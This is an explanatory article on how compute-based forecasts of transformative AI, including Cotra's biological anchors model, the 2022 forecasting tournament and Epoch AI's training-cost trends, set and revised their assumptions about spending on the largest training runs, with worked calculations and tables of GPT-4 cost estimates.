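# How compute-based AI forecasts revised their spending assumptions after 2022

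## How a spending assumption becomes a forecast date

A compute-based forecast estimates when an AI milestone will arrive by comparing the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable system with the computation developers will be able to afford. Forecasters count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Training is the process that sets the numbers inside a neural network before anyone uses it. The method relies on the observation that developers have made systems more capable largely by using more computation in training.

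The amount of computation a developer can afford depends on the price of chips and on its willingness to spend, meaning how many dollars it would put into computation for its largest training run in a given year. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Published training runs then cost on the order of a few million dollars, and any estimate of spending in 2030 or 2040 was close to a guess. Forecasters have since revised those estimates several times, sometimes downwards.

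### The identity behind the forecasts

Two relations do most of the work:

training computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

computation required = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020

The forecast date is the first year in which available computation reaches the amount required. Many forecasters multiply physical computation by the gain from better algorithms, call the product effective compute, and compare it with a fixed requirement. This gives the same date as dividing the requirement by the gain.

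FLOP per dollar has to be calculated, because a chip's price buys a rate of computation and not an amount. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, multiplies three numbers: the chip's peak speed per dollar of purchase price, the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice (35%), and the time before the owner replaces the chip (two years). Chips offering 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, roughly the 2017 level, then yield about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. These assumptions are rough, and Epoch AI's range of one to four years for the replacement time can by itself halve or double the answer.

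Cotra estimated the requirement as a probability distribution based on six comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. For each year, she calculated the share of the distribution that lay below the computation a developer could then afford. That share is the probability that somebody could by then pay to train a transformative system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The probability reached one half in 2052.

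### Cotra's starting point in 2020

Cotra's spending path rises steeply until 2025 and more slowly after that. Spending on the largest training run is about $20 million at the end of 2020, $80 million at the end of 2021, and $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years, levelling off towards a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows at about 3% a year. The amounts are in 2020 dollars and cover only the final training run.

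Cotra based the two-year doubling on what companies could pay. Large technology firms each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so she found it likely that a single training run could cost low hundreds of billions by 2040. Spending would have to double roughly every two years to reach that level from $1 billion in 2025. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a government might devote about 0.75% of GDP a year to a project for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years, reasoning that transformative AI would be worth more. The whole project could therefore cost 5% of one year's GDP, and she assumed that it would cost five times as much as its final training run, so the ceiling for that run was 1% of GDP.

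Cotra already assumed that spending would grow very fast up to 2025. Epoch AI interprets her as believing that the rapid growth of recent years would continue until then and afterwards slow to roughly the long-run pace of hardware improvement. She came to doubt her 2025 spending figure in 2022, but that figure and the timing of the slowdown are separate assumptions, so an error in one doesn't imply an error in the other.

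### What a faster growth rate does to the date

Spending that doubles every two years takes about 13.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion, a hundredfold increase or about 6.6 doublings. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found much faster growth. Among models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released, the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the same increase takes about 5.3 years. If spending starts at $1 billion at the beginning of 2025, it passes $100 billion in spring 2038 at the slower rate and in spring 2030 at the faster one. The 95% confidence interval for the measured growth factor is 2.0 to 3.1 a year, which gives a range of 6.6 to 4.1 years for the hundredfold increase.

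An eight-year difference in the spending path moves the forecast by less than eight years, because prices and algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose a milestone needs 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of 2025. Cotra's inputs give 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in that year, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2,500 times too little. She assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that the requirement would halve every two to three years. If both take 2.5 years, each multiplies effective compute by about 1.32 a year. If spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.41 times a year, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year and meets the requirement in late 2033. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, effective compute grows about 4.2 times a year and meets it in the middle of 2030.

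Faster spending makes the forecast date a little over three years earlier, moving it from 2033 to 2030. The training run that reaches the milestone then costs about $120 billion instead of about $20 billion, because chips are more expensive and algorithms less efficient in 2030 than in 2033.

The same calculation shows how spending compares with the other inputs. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put the actual gain from algorithms at about 3 times a year, against the 1.3 or so that Cotra had used. Using the higher rate in the example, with Cotra's spending path unchanged, moves the date to the middle of 2029, a bigger change than the faster spending produced. (The post also says the older forecasts assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year. That looks like a slip, since 3.6 is also its figure for the growth of physical computation on Epoch AI's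 data, and Cotra's own inputs multiply out to about 2.5.) Spending was therefore probably not the least accurate input in Cotra's forecast.

The ceiling on spending changes the forecast for more distant milestones. Epoch AI put 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If that limit grows 3% a year and spending grows at a constant rate until it hits the limit, spending that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year gets there in about 2031, and spending that doubles every two years in about 2042. Cotra's actual curve starts to flatten gradually well before that. Once spending reaches the ceiling, effective compute grows only through falling prices, better algorithms and 3% economic growth. In the example, each further factor of ten in the requirement then takes about 3.9 years to cover instead of 1.6. After 2042 the two paths coincide, because both developers are spending the same 1%. A forecaster who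 raises only the growth rate therefore moves probability into the next decade or so, and has to change the ceiling to alter the later part of the forecast.

### Three things that people call spending

Cotra uses "willingness to spend" to mean training-run spending, which is the cost of the computation used in one final training run. According to Epoch AI, such a figure excludes experiments and failed runs, data collection, staff, hardware upkeep, and the computation for serving users afterwards. Two larger quantities are easy to mistake for it. Annual compute spending is what one developer pays in a year for all its computation, across experiments, training and serving users. AI capital expenditure is what companies invest in a year in data centres, chips and related equipment, most of which lasts several years.

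A company's spending on data centres and the cost of its largest training run can change at very different rates. For example, a hypothetical company buys a data centre for $40 billion, uses it for four years, and counts $10 billion as the cost of each year, ignoring electricity. Its largest training run uses 5% of the available chip time in the first year and 20% in the second, so the cost of its largest run rises from $500 million to $2 billion while the yearly cost of the data centre stays the same.

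| | Year of purchase | First year of use | Second year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure | $40 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Annual compute spending | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Training-run spending | $0 | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |

From the first year of use to the second, training-run spending quadruples while annual compute spending stays flat and the company invests nothing. Annual compute spending could also rise with no change in the company's largest run, if it gained users and rented more chips to serve them.

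Most of the large numbers in the news measure the two broader quantities, annual compute spending and capital expenditure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which also put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives $380 billion as the 2025 capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms. This is well above 1% of US GDP, but it does not mean that anyone has reached Cotra's ceiling, because the sum covers five companies, equipment that will last years, and some investment that has little to do with AI.

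Careful writers also conflate spending on chips and data centres with the cost of a single training run. Astral Codex Ten describes willingness to spend as the money companies will put into AI "in the form of chips and data centers", and credits Cotra with more or less predicting the wave of data-centre construction, but her input was the cost of one run. The post's formula therefore differs from hers, multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar and by the length of the training run. Spending on chips has to be multiplied by training time because the same cluster does twice as much work in six months as in three. The cost of a run already accounts for training time, since a longer run uses up more of the chips' life and costs more.

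A project's capital expenditure can be much larger than its training-run spending. Epoch AI asked what a national AI project could train if the United States gave it the share of GDP that went to NASA at the peak of Apollo, about $244 billion a year today. Three years of investment at that level, or $732 billion in capital expenditure, would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The run would use the hardware for only 100 days of a working life of perhaps two years, so training-run spending would be about $100 billion. A forecaster who compares the $732 billion with a ceiling on the cost of a single run will conclude that the project is out of reach, even though the $100 billion is well below that ceiling.

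### Where forecasters get the number

Cotra chose her spending values by judgement, weighing company finances against historical megaprojects, and little else is possible for years far beyond the data. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her inputs for prices, algorithms and spending are single values, so uncertainty about them never reaches the final distribution of dates, however wide the distribution of requirements is. Cotra did vary these inputs in a separate sensitivity analysis, as the comment acknowledges, but her headline probabilities do not include that variation. Because of this omission and a hardware forecast it considers too optimistic, the comment expects later and less certain dates. One reader replied that wider uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, which seems right for spending in particular. In the example above, a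 forecaster who thought growth of 2.4 and of 1.4 times a year equally likely would have to give equal weight to mid-2030 and late 2033.

Other forecasters estimate what past training runs cost, fit a growth rate and extend the trend, usually until it reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI did this in 2023 with 124 systems. It estimated that the most expensive, from mid-2022, cost $3.27 million, and that costs across the whole set grew by an average of 0.49 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The ceiling of $233 billion is 4.86 orders of magnitude higher, so the trend reaches it about ten years later, in 2032. This method relies on what developers did pay rather than a guess about what they would be willing to pay. But it can't by itself explain why the trend would continue, and the result depends on which systems the forecaster counts.

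A third group of forecasts makes spending respond to AI itself. In the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, the growth of spending jumps once investors grasp the economic potential of AI, an event he calls wake-up. The forecaster assumes how useful AI must be before investors react and how strongly they react, and the model derives the spending path from those assumptions. This adds a feedback loop that is missing from forecasts based on judgement or extrapolation, in which more capable systems attract money that pays for the computation to train still more capable systems. An error in the timing of wake-up therefore affects everything the model forecasts after it.

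The remaining approach starts from the supply of chips, power and data centres and estimates how much computing power anyone could assemble. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that the computing power available to the leading AI company will grow fortyfold by December 2027. About tenfold of that comes from growth in the world's stock of AI chips, and the leading companies' shares of the stock roughly triple over the same period. The forecaster works out the cost of the hardware afterwards and has to check separately that somebody would pay it. Over a few years this approach can be more reliable than guessing budgets, because chip factories and power stations take years to build however much a buyer can spend. Over twenty years it is much less reliable, because what the industry can build by then depends on what buyers are prepared to pay for now.

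## The cautious forecasts of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published an update to her forecast. She moved her date for transformative AI ten years earlier, but became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Between June and October, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and some of its questions covered the same inputs as her model. The typical forecaster expected the largest run to cost a small fraction of $1 billion, and expected the cost to grow slowly for decades. Cotra and the tournament's forecasters all made their predictions before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

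### What Cotra changed about spending

Cotra had done most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020. Two years later she described its forecasts of chip prices, algorithms and spending as simple trendlines that she hadn't thought about very much. It bothered her that the report had chip prices and algorithms improving at fixed rates, regardless of investment in research. She now thought it better to estimate how much progress a given amount of research investment produces, and then to forecast the investment. If AI systems had lucrative uses in the near term, companies would probably put more money into hardware and software research than the historical trend implied, and both would improve faster than in her report. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson, whose own model came out the next year, with the research that worked out the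 details.

This argument is more about research budgets than about the cost of a training run. Extra research raises FLOP per dollar and the gain from algorithms, but it doesn't change how many dollars a developer puts into its final run. The profits that pay for research could also pay for larger runs, and Cotra presented the point as being about spending as well as research, but she gave no new dollar figures for it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a 2023 post by Rose Hadshar written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared Cotra's inputs with the tournament's. It used Cotra's 2022 value for FLOP per dollar and her 2020 values for spending.

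Cotra revised one spending figure downwards. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that a major market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. Fortune (2022) also reported in July that technology shares had fallen furthest as rising interest rates drove investors out of speculative stocks.

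Microsoft or Alphabet could have paid for a $1 billion training run with about 1% of its cash, so it is less obvious why falling share prices should affect one. But Cotra's 2025 figure depended on companies' willingness to spend as well as on what they could afford. In the passages of her report that Hadshar reproduces, she assumed that excitement about deep learning would lead companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run before such runs earned much. Executives who are cutting costs seem less likely to fund research on those terms.

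Her argument for above-trend investment also depended on lucrative applications, which she wasn't seeing in 2022. She was somewhat surprised by how little commercial use companies had made of language models, and counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later. When asked in the comments what she had been looking for, she mentioned assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's code-writing model Codex seemed to.

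Cotra's clearest statement about long-run spending is also in the comments. Her new probabilities for transformative AI were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reader noted that the probability rose by 3.75 percentage points a year just before 2040 and only one point a year afterwards. Cotra replied that developers could raise spending quickly in 2022 because they were starting from a low level. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing that quickly. The probability would then rise more slowly because the inputs would be growing more slowly, though she wasn't sure exactly how this worked out. The reader accepted that growth would slow, but thought Cotra would have to be very sure it slowed around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop. The reader's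 objection seems right, since uncertainty about the timing would spread the slowdown over many years.

Cotra's comment-thread figure of tens of billions of dollars in the 2040s is lower than her 2020 figure of about $100 billion for a final training run by 2040. The comment was a quick reply rather than a revised forecast, and she may have been speaking loosely. Still, nothing she wrote in 2022 about training-run spending was higher than her 2020 path.

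### Why her date moved ten years earlier

Cotra nevertheless moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and the first three concern how much computation a transformative system needs. She had previously imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most AI research work would be enough. Such a system probably wouldn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which removed her main reason for expecting training to need a very large amount of computation. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a human brain would suffice.

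The argument about investment came fourth. After it came the continued success of scaling and some surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, and last a correction to the price of computation. The correction is easy to confuse with a change in spending, because it also gives developers more computation in every year. As Hadshar records, it had three parts:

- Cotra had based her price on the V100, a chip from 2018, while the A100, released in late 2020, offered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
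- She had used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, and large companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that training achieves about a third of a chip's peak speed, and developers had since reached about half.

Multiplying 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 gives a factor of about 9.4. This raised her estimate for 2020 from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to nearly 10¹⁸, and her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

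How far this correction moves a forecast depends on how fast effective compute is growing. At the growth rates in the earlier example, a factor of 9.4 brings any milestone forward by about two and a half years while spending doubles every two years, and by nearly four years once spending has reached its ceiling. Cotra's 2020 median fell in that later, slower period, so the correction could account for about four of the ten years, although she listed it last. Any division of the ten years among her reasons is rough, because her new median was an overall judgement and not the output of a rerun model.

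The correction also made her doubts about the $1 billion run much less important, because the computation her report had expected to cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $105 million at the new price.

### The tournament's spending forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 were experts in subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and could change their answers until 31 October 2022.

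The forecasters answered three questions about computation rather than about Cotra's model itself. They predicted how much developers would spend on computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed at the same dates. They also predicted how much less computation it would take by 2024 and 2030 to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model. She relied mainly on the superforecasters because 31 or 32 of them answered each question, compared with only five or six AI specialists.

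Each forecaster gave a range as well as a best guess. Hadshar's most aggressive spending figure is the median of the forecasters' 95th percentiles, and her most conservative is the median of their 5th percentiles. These figures show what a typical superforecaster considered barely possible, and some individuals will have given more extreme ones. The last row of the table extends the 2024 figures at the stated doubling times. For Cotra, this gives a rough value close to her ceiling of 1% of GDP.

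| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive | Cotra (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest run, 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million | $1 billion (2025) |
| Doubling time after that | 11.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Implied cost in 2050 | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion | about $500 billion |

Even the aggressive path only gets to Cotra's 2025 figure in 2050. (Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years instead of two, apparently to allow for slower growth later, and Cotra agreed when she reviewed the post that it made sense to treat this as the rate from 2025 onwards.)

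The 8.4-year doubling time is an average of moderate growth until 2030 and much slower growth afterwards. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was about $100 million, so they expected spending to double about every four years until then, and only about every twelve or thirteen years between 2030 and 2050.

### Why the forecasters expected so little

The low forecasts mostly came from people who multiplied the cost of current systems by a modest factor. In the rationales that Hadshar reproduces, one team observed that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. It put AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, in the same range as PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022. Another team compared recent costs with the trend in a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which had found that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling every three to four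 months. On that trend, a run in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had cost $4.6 million. The team also argued that if the trend continued, a run would cost more than the total budgets of the largest companies by 2023 or 2024, so the trend had to end at some point and seemed to have ended already.

The downturn that worried Cotra also appears in the rationales. One team wrote that the period of easy money might be over, and cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google. For the longer term, forecasters expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in models. Some thought developers would build large systems out of separately trained parts, so that no single training run would need to be very expensive even if total spending rose a lot. One forecaster suggested that companies had been training large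 models to show off and would soon act more sensibly.

Several teams in the tournament relied on a DeepMind result from early 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model in it. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that there wasn't enough text to train models above about 100 billion parameters properly (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), so developers would build smaller models and spend less on computation. It predicted that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Cotra, who had fixed the size of a transformative model by comparison with the brain, concluded from the same result that a model of that size needed more data, and so more computation, than she had thought. Both the lower supply of computation and the higher requirement make the forecast date later.

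Forecasters who gave higher numbers cited competition between rich companies, the money AI would earn as it improved, and the chance of a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Cotra had made a similar argument from company finances. She had also argued that published costs were misleading because the largest run at any time was probably unannounced and might be two to eight times as large as the largest published one. The tournament's question also covered unreleased systems, but Hadshar notes that the forecasters didn't mention them. Multiplying their median by eight gives $280 million, which is close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million but far below $1 billion.

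Cotra's own near-term forecasts looked doubtful by then. If the largest published run cost about $10 million, her forecast of an $80 million run by the end of 2021 could have been right only if a secret run had cost as much as the very top of her range for such runs. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would have required costs to rise a hundredfold in about three years.

The forecast of $35 million for 2024 was therefore defensible given what the public knew. Extending the cost trend in Epoch AI's 2023 dataset from mid-2022 gives about $55 million for the end of 2024, somewhat more than the forecast. The forecasters departed more from the record in expecting growth to slow so much afterwards. They had evidence of a pause among the most expensive systems, but it came from a handful of published systems, and they used it to forecast nearly three decades.

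By the time Hadshar's post appeared in July 2023, Epoch AI had estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million. The largest training run had therefore probably passed even the 2024 forecast in the same year the forecasters made it.

### From 2050 to 2090

Hadshar then put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model but kept its distribution of computing requirements. The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The probability that somebody could afford enough computation fell from 46% to 20% by 2050 and from 78% to 60% by 2100. The median was about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs and later than 2100 with the most conservative.

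The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, against 2.5 in Cotra's model, which makes the date later too. They expected algorithms to improve faster than she did, which makes it earlier, though their forecast was for image recognition and may be weak evidence about general systems. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest single cause of the difference between the forecasts. By 2050, the largest developer spends more than a thousand times as much on Cotra's 2020 path as on the superforecasters' median path, while each dollar buys only about seven times as much computation.

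The 46% comes from the original 2020 model, before Cotra corrected the price of computation and lowered her bar for transformative AI. Comparing 2090 with her 2022 median of 2040 would attribute those changes to a disagreement about spending and prices, even though the tournament had no questions about most of them.

The 2090 date also probably doesn't reflect anyone's view. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 35%. The superforecasters evidently didn't accept her requirements. If they had, they would probably have forecast higher spending, as one participant in the later discussion pointed out. Cotra's spending path after 2025 assumes that a developer sees a chance to train a transformative system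 and pays accordingly, but someone who thinks such a system is very unlikely this century has no reason to expect anyone to pay $100 billion for one. Combining her requirements with their budgets therefore gives a date that is probably too late for people who accept those requirements.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, found that the low spending forecasts also differed substantially from the investment assumptions in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. This model is separate from Cotra's and estimates the computing requirement from the measured performance of language models.

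### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison and later co-wrote AI 2027, was baffled by the spending forecasts. He argued in the comments that they were implausible even given what people knew at the time. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computation. GPT-3 followed, and many people took it as proof that larger models were worth paying for. He said the aggressive forecast for a single run more than a decade later was only about a quarter of the computation Microsoft had already provided.

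He had calculated that from Hadshar's average doubling time, but corrected himself after learning that the forecasters' actual 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million, which makes the proportion a half instead of a quarter. He still thought his criticism was basically right, if a bit overblown, because the median forecast for 2030, $100 million, was not far above what the largest run had already cost.

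Another participant replied that the figures were low but not ridiculous, because the forecasters had answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI, and before outsiders had serious information about GPT-4. Kokotajlo conceded the point about timing and returned to the 2019 investment, which had been public for three years.

The 2019 investment is weaker evidence than he made it sound, because it paid for several years of computation across all of OpenAI's work rather than one run. GPT-3 cost about 1% of the $500 million. But Cotra had already allowed for this difference in her report, where she expected a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final run. At ten times, $500 million would support a $50 million run, more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. At two times, it would support a $250 million run, enough for their aggressive figure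 for 2030. A forecaster in mid-2022 who started from the money developers had already raised, instead of the cost of their published systems, would have had good reason to forecast higher spending.

Kokotajlo also thought that the comparison left out the most important input, the distribution of requirements. Keeping Cotra's spending, prices and algorithms but using a distribution he found reasonable, he got a median of around 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirements mattered more, but answered that the other inputs still shifted the median by forty years for anyone who accepted Cotra's distribution. Another reader suggested that the tournament's numbers would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's date, because they include almost no growth in spending.

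Hadshar's own view was much closer to Cotra's than to the tournament's. She thought Cotra's forecast for 2025 was a bit too aggressive and the superforecasters' much too conservative. She chose $650 million, which she admitted was a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative figure and her main one. After that, she assumed spending would double every three years. She gave almost no weight to the tournament's long-run spending forecasts because its near-term ones had already been so wrong.

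## Extrapolating the measured growth in training costs

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published an extrapolation of training costs from 124 past training runs. It relied much less on opinions about future budgets than the forecasts of 2022 had. The argument for this approach is that a company that pays for a training run has already weighed the price of chips, its own finances and the likely value of the result, so a forecaster who extends the trend doesn't need a separate view on each. The argument is stronger when growth has been long and steady. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* measured eight years of such growth and concluded in 2024 that it was unlikely to stall in the next few years.

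### From FLOP to a trend in dollars

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, but outsiders can often work out how much computation it used from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Cottier therefore started from FLOP and divided by FLOP per dollar. His inputs for GPT-3 show the steps:

1. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. OpenAI used V100 chips, at about $9,000 each. Spread over two years of constant use, that comes to $0.52 an hour.
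3. A V100 can perform 112 trillion FLOP per second at its peak. At 35% of that speed it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar.
4. Dividing the first number by the last gives about $1.1 million.

Epoch AI could do this for only the 48 of 124 systems that Cottier knew had used Nvidia chips. To cover the whole set, he took FLOP per dollar from the average trend across 470 graphics chips, in which it doubles about every two and a half years. This method puts GPT-3's training cost at $700,000. Its estimates are about half those based on the actual chips, probably because Nvidia charges a premium for data-centre chips.

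He then plotted the logarithm of each cost against the system's publication date and fitted a straight line. Growth at a constant percentage rate looks straight on such a plot, and the slope gives the growth in orders of magnitude a year. To measure the uncertainty, he refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every system's computation by a random factor between a half and two. The slope was 0.51 for all 124 systems and 0.44 for the 48. A weighted combination gave his main result of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. This means costs multiplied by about 3.1 each year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.6.

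However, each cost in the larger dataset was calculated by dividing the amount of computation by a smooth trend in FLOP per dollar, rather than observed directly. The dollar trend therefore mostly reflects growth in computation. In orders of magnitude, cost growth must equal growth in computation minus growth in FLOP per dollar. Computation grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and FLOP per dollar by 0.12, which leaves 0.53, close to the fitted 0.51.

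### When a run would cost 1% of GDP

Cottier also fitted a separate line to 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their date. Their costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval: 0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6 times. The two trends can't both last, because by 2030 the average notable system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one only $80 million.

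Much of the gap comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $1.5 million, and no system cost more for about four years. An expensive system near the start of a short series flattens the fitted trend. The AlphaGo systems also affect the broader trend. Its slope rises from 0.44 to 0.58 if the fit starts in October 2017, after the last of them, instead of September 2015. Cottier still thought the slower trend was the better guide to the long run, and took it as a sign that spending growth might be slowing earlier than Cotra had expected.

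His projected dates for a training run costing $233 billion (1% of US GDP in 2021) depend heavily on which trend he used. The last two rows of the table include his adjustments.

| Basis | Starting cost | Growth a year | Date (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 3.1 times | 2032 (2031–2036) |
| Large-scale systems | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 1.6 times | 2047 (2035–2071) |
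| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million, 2025 | 2.0 times | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| His view after weighing other people's | $380 million, 2025 | 1.6 times | 2040 (2033–2062) |

Combining the two trends gave Cottier a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, which would take the cost of a training run to about $200 billion by 2035. For comparison, Alphabet's revenue in 2021 was $258 billion. He put the chance of such an expensive run by 2035 above 10% but not above 50%, so his best guess for growth had to be lower. He also lowered it because Cotra had argued that growth would slow after 2025, and because a 2022 analysis by Lohn and Musser, of the think tank CSET, had extended an even faster trend until one training run cost as much as US GDP, in about 2027. Cottier cut the 0.39 by a quarter, to about 0.3. For the version that defers more to Cotra, he cut the 0.39 by half, to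 0.2. He said he chose the size of the cuts by intuition.

He also raised the starting cost. The plain trend gives about $60 million for the beginning of 2025, but he had reasons to think his estimates were too low. Using the average price trend gave about half the cost that using the actual chips did, and other people's estimates were higher still. For Google's PaLM, they ranged from $9 million to $23 million, against his $3.2 million. Those estimates used cloud companies' hourly rates for renting chips, and he thought they were at least twice what Google would have paid. He still moved part of the way towards them.

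The 2040 date therefore isn't independent support for Cotra's view that spending would slow, because much of the slowdown it assumes comes from her. The plain trend, which gives 2032, is closer to independent evidence. But it assumes a constant growth rate, and Cottier expected growth to exceed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year at some point, perhaps for two to five years, once AI was clearly affecting the economy, for example by automating 1% of jobs.

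### The 2024 estimates

Cottier returned to the question in 2024 with five colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University. They wanted to follow the most expensive systems, so *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* covers only models that were in the top ten by computation on release. This left 41 of the 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 that had usable estimates of computation.

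The team's preferred method is amortisation, which spreads the cost of hardware over its useful life. Because a cluster of chips keeps much of its value after a training run, the run's cost is only the value the cluster loses during the run, plus electricity. The team assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% of the price after one year. If a developer buys a cluster for $800 million and starts a 90-day run a year later, the cluster is worth about $580 million at the start and loses about 8% of that during the run, so the run costs about $46 million before electricity. The method also includes the servers around the chips and the network between them, which the 2023 study left out and which on average make up almost half the total.

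The second, simpler method multiplies the number of chip-hours by the price of renting the chip from a cloud company, normally at the discount for a three-year commitment. The resulting costs are about twice as high on average, partly because rental prices include the cloud company's profit and most leading developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. But the growth rates are similar. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year with amortisation (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 a year with rental prices (2.1 to 3.1). An error that multiplies every model's cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

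The most expensive model in the sample was GPT-4, at $40 million. If the cost of the largest publicly announced run grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it will reach $1 billion, a 25-fold increase, in about 3.7 years, around the start of 2027. The paper says this could happen sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The 2027 date is also slightly late as a forecast of spending, because it refers to a model's release, which comes after training. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

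### What GPT-4 cost

Other estimates for GPT-4 are up to twenty times higher, mostly because they measure different things. *Report on frontier model training* puts the model's cost at half a billion dollars, a figure meant to cover the investment a developer needs to produce such a model. It also estimates about $60 million for renting the hardware for the final training run alone, not far from the 2024 paper's figure.

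| What the estimate covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and electricity, final run | $40 million | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |
| Renting the hardware, final run | about $60 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
| Lost hardware value, all experiments and training | $90 million | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |
| Investment needed to produce the model | $500 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
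| Buying the hardware | $800 million | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |

Only the first two rows show training-run spending as Cotra defines it. Treating the $500 million figure as the cost of the final run would suggest that spending in 2022 was already close to her $1 billion forecast for 2025. Based on the $40 million figure, spending still had to grow 25-fold to reach that forecast.

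The 2024 paper also estimates that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-4, GPT-3, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, counting their shares in the company as pay. It estimates that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final training run.

### Why the two studies disagree

The new costing method changed the estimates for individual models less than one might expect. For example, PaLM's estimated cost was $3.2 million in the 2023 study and is $3 million in the table Epoch AI now maintains using the amortisation method.

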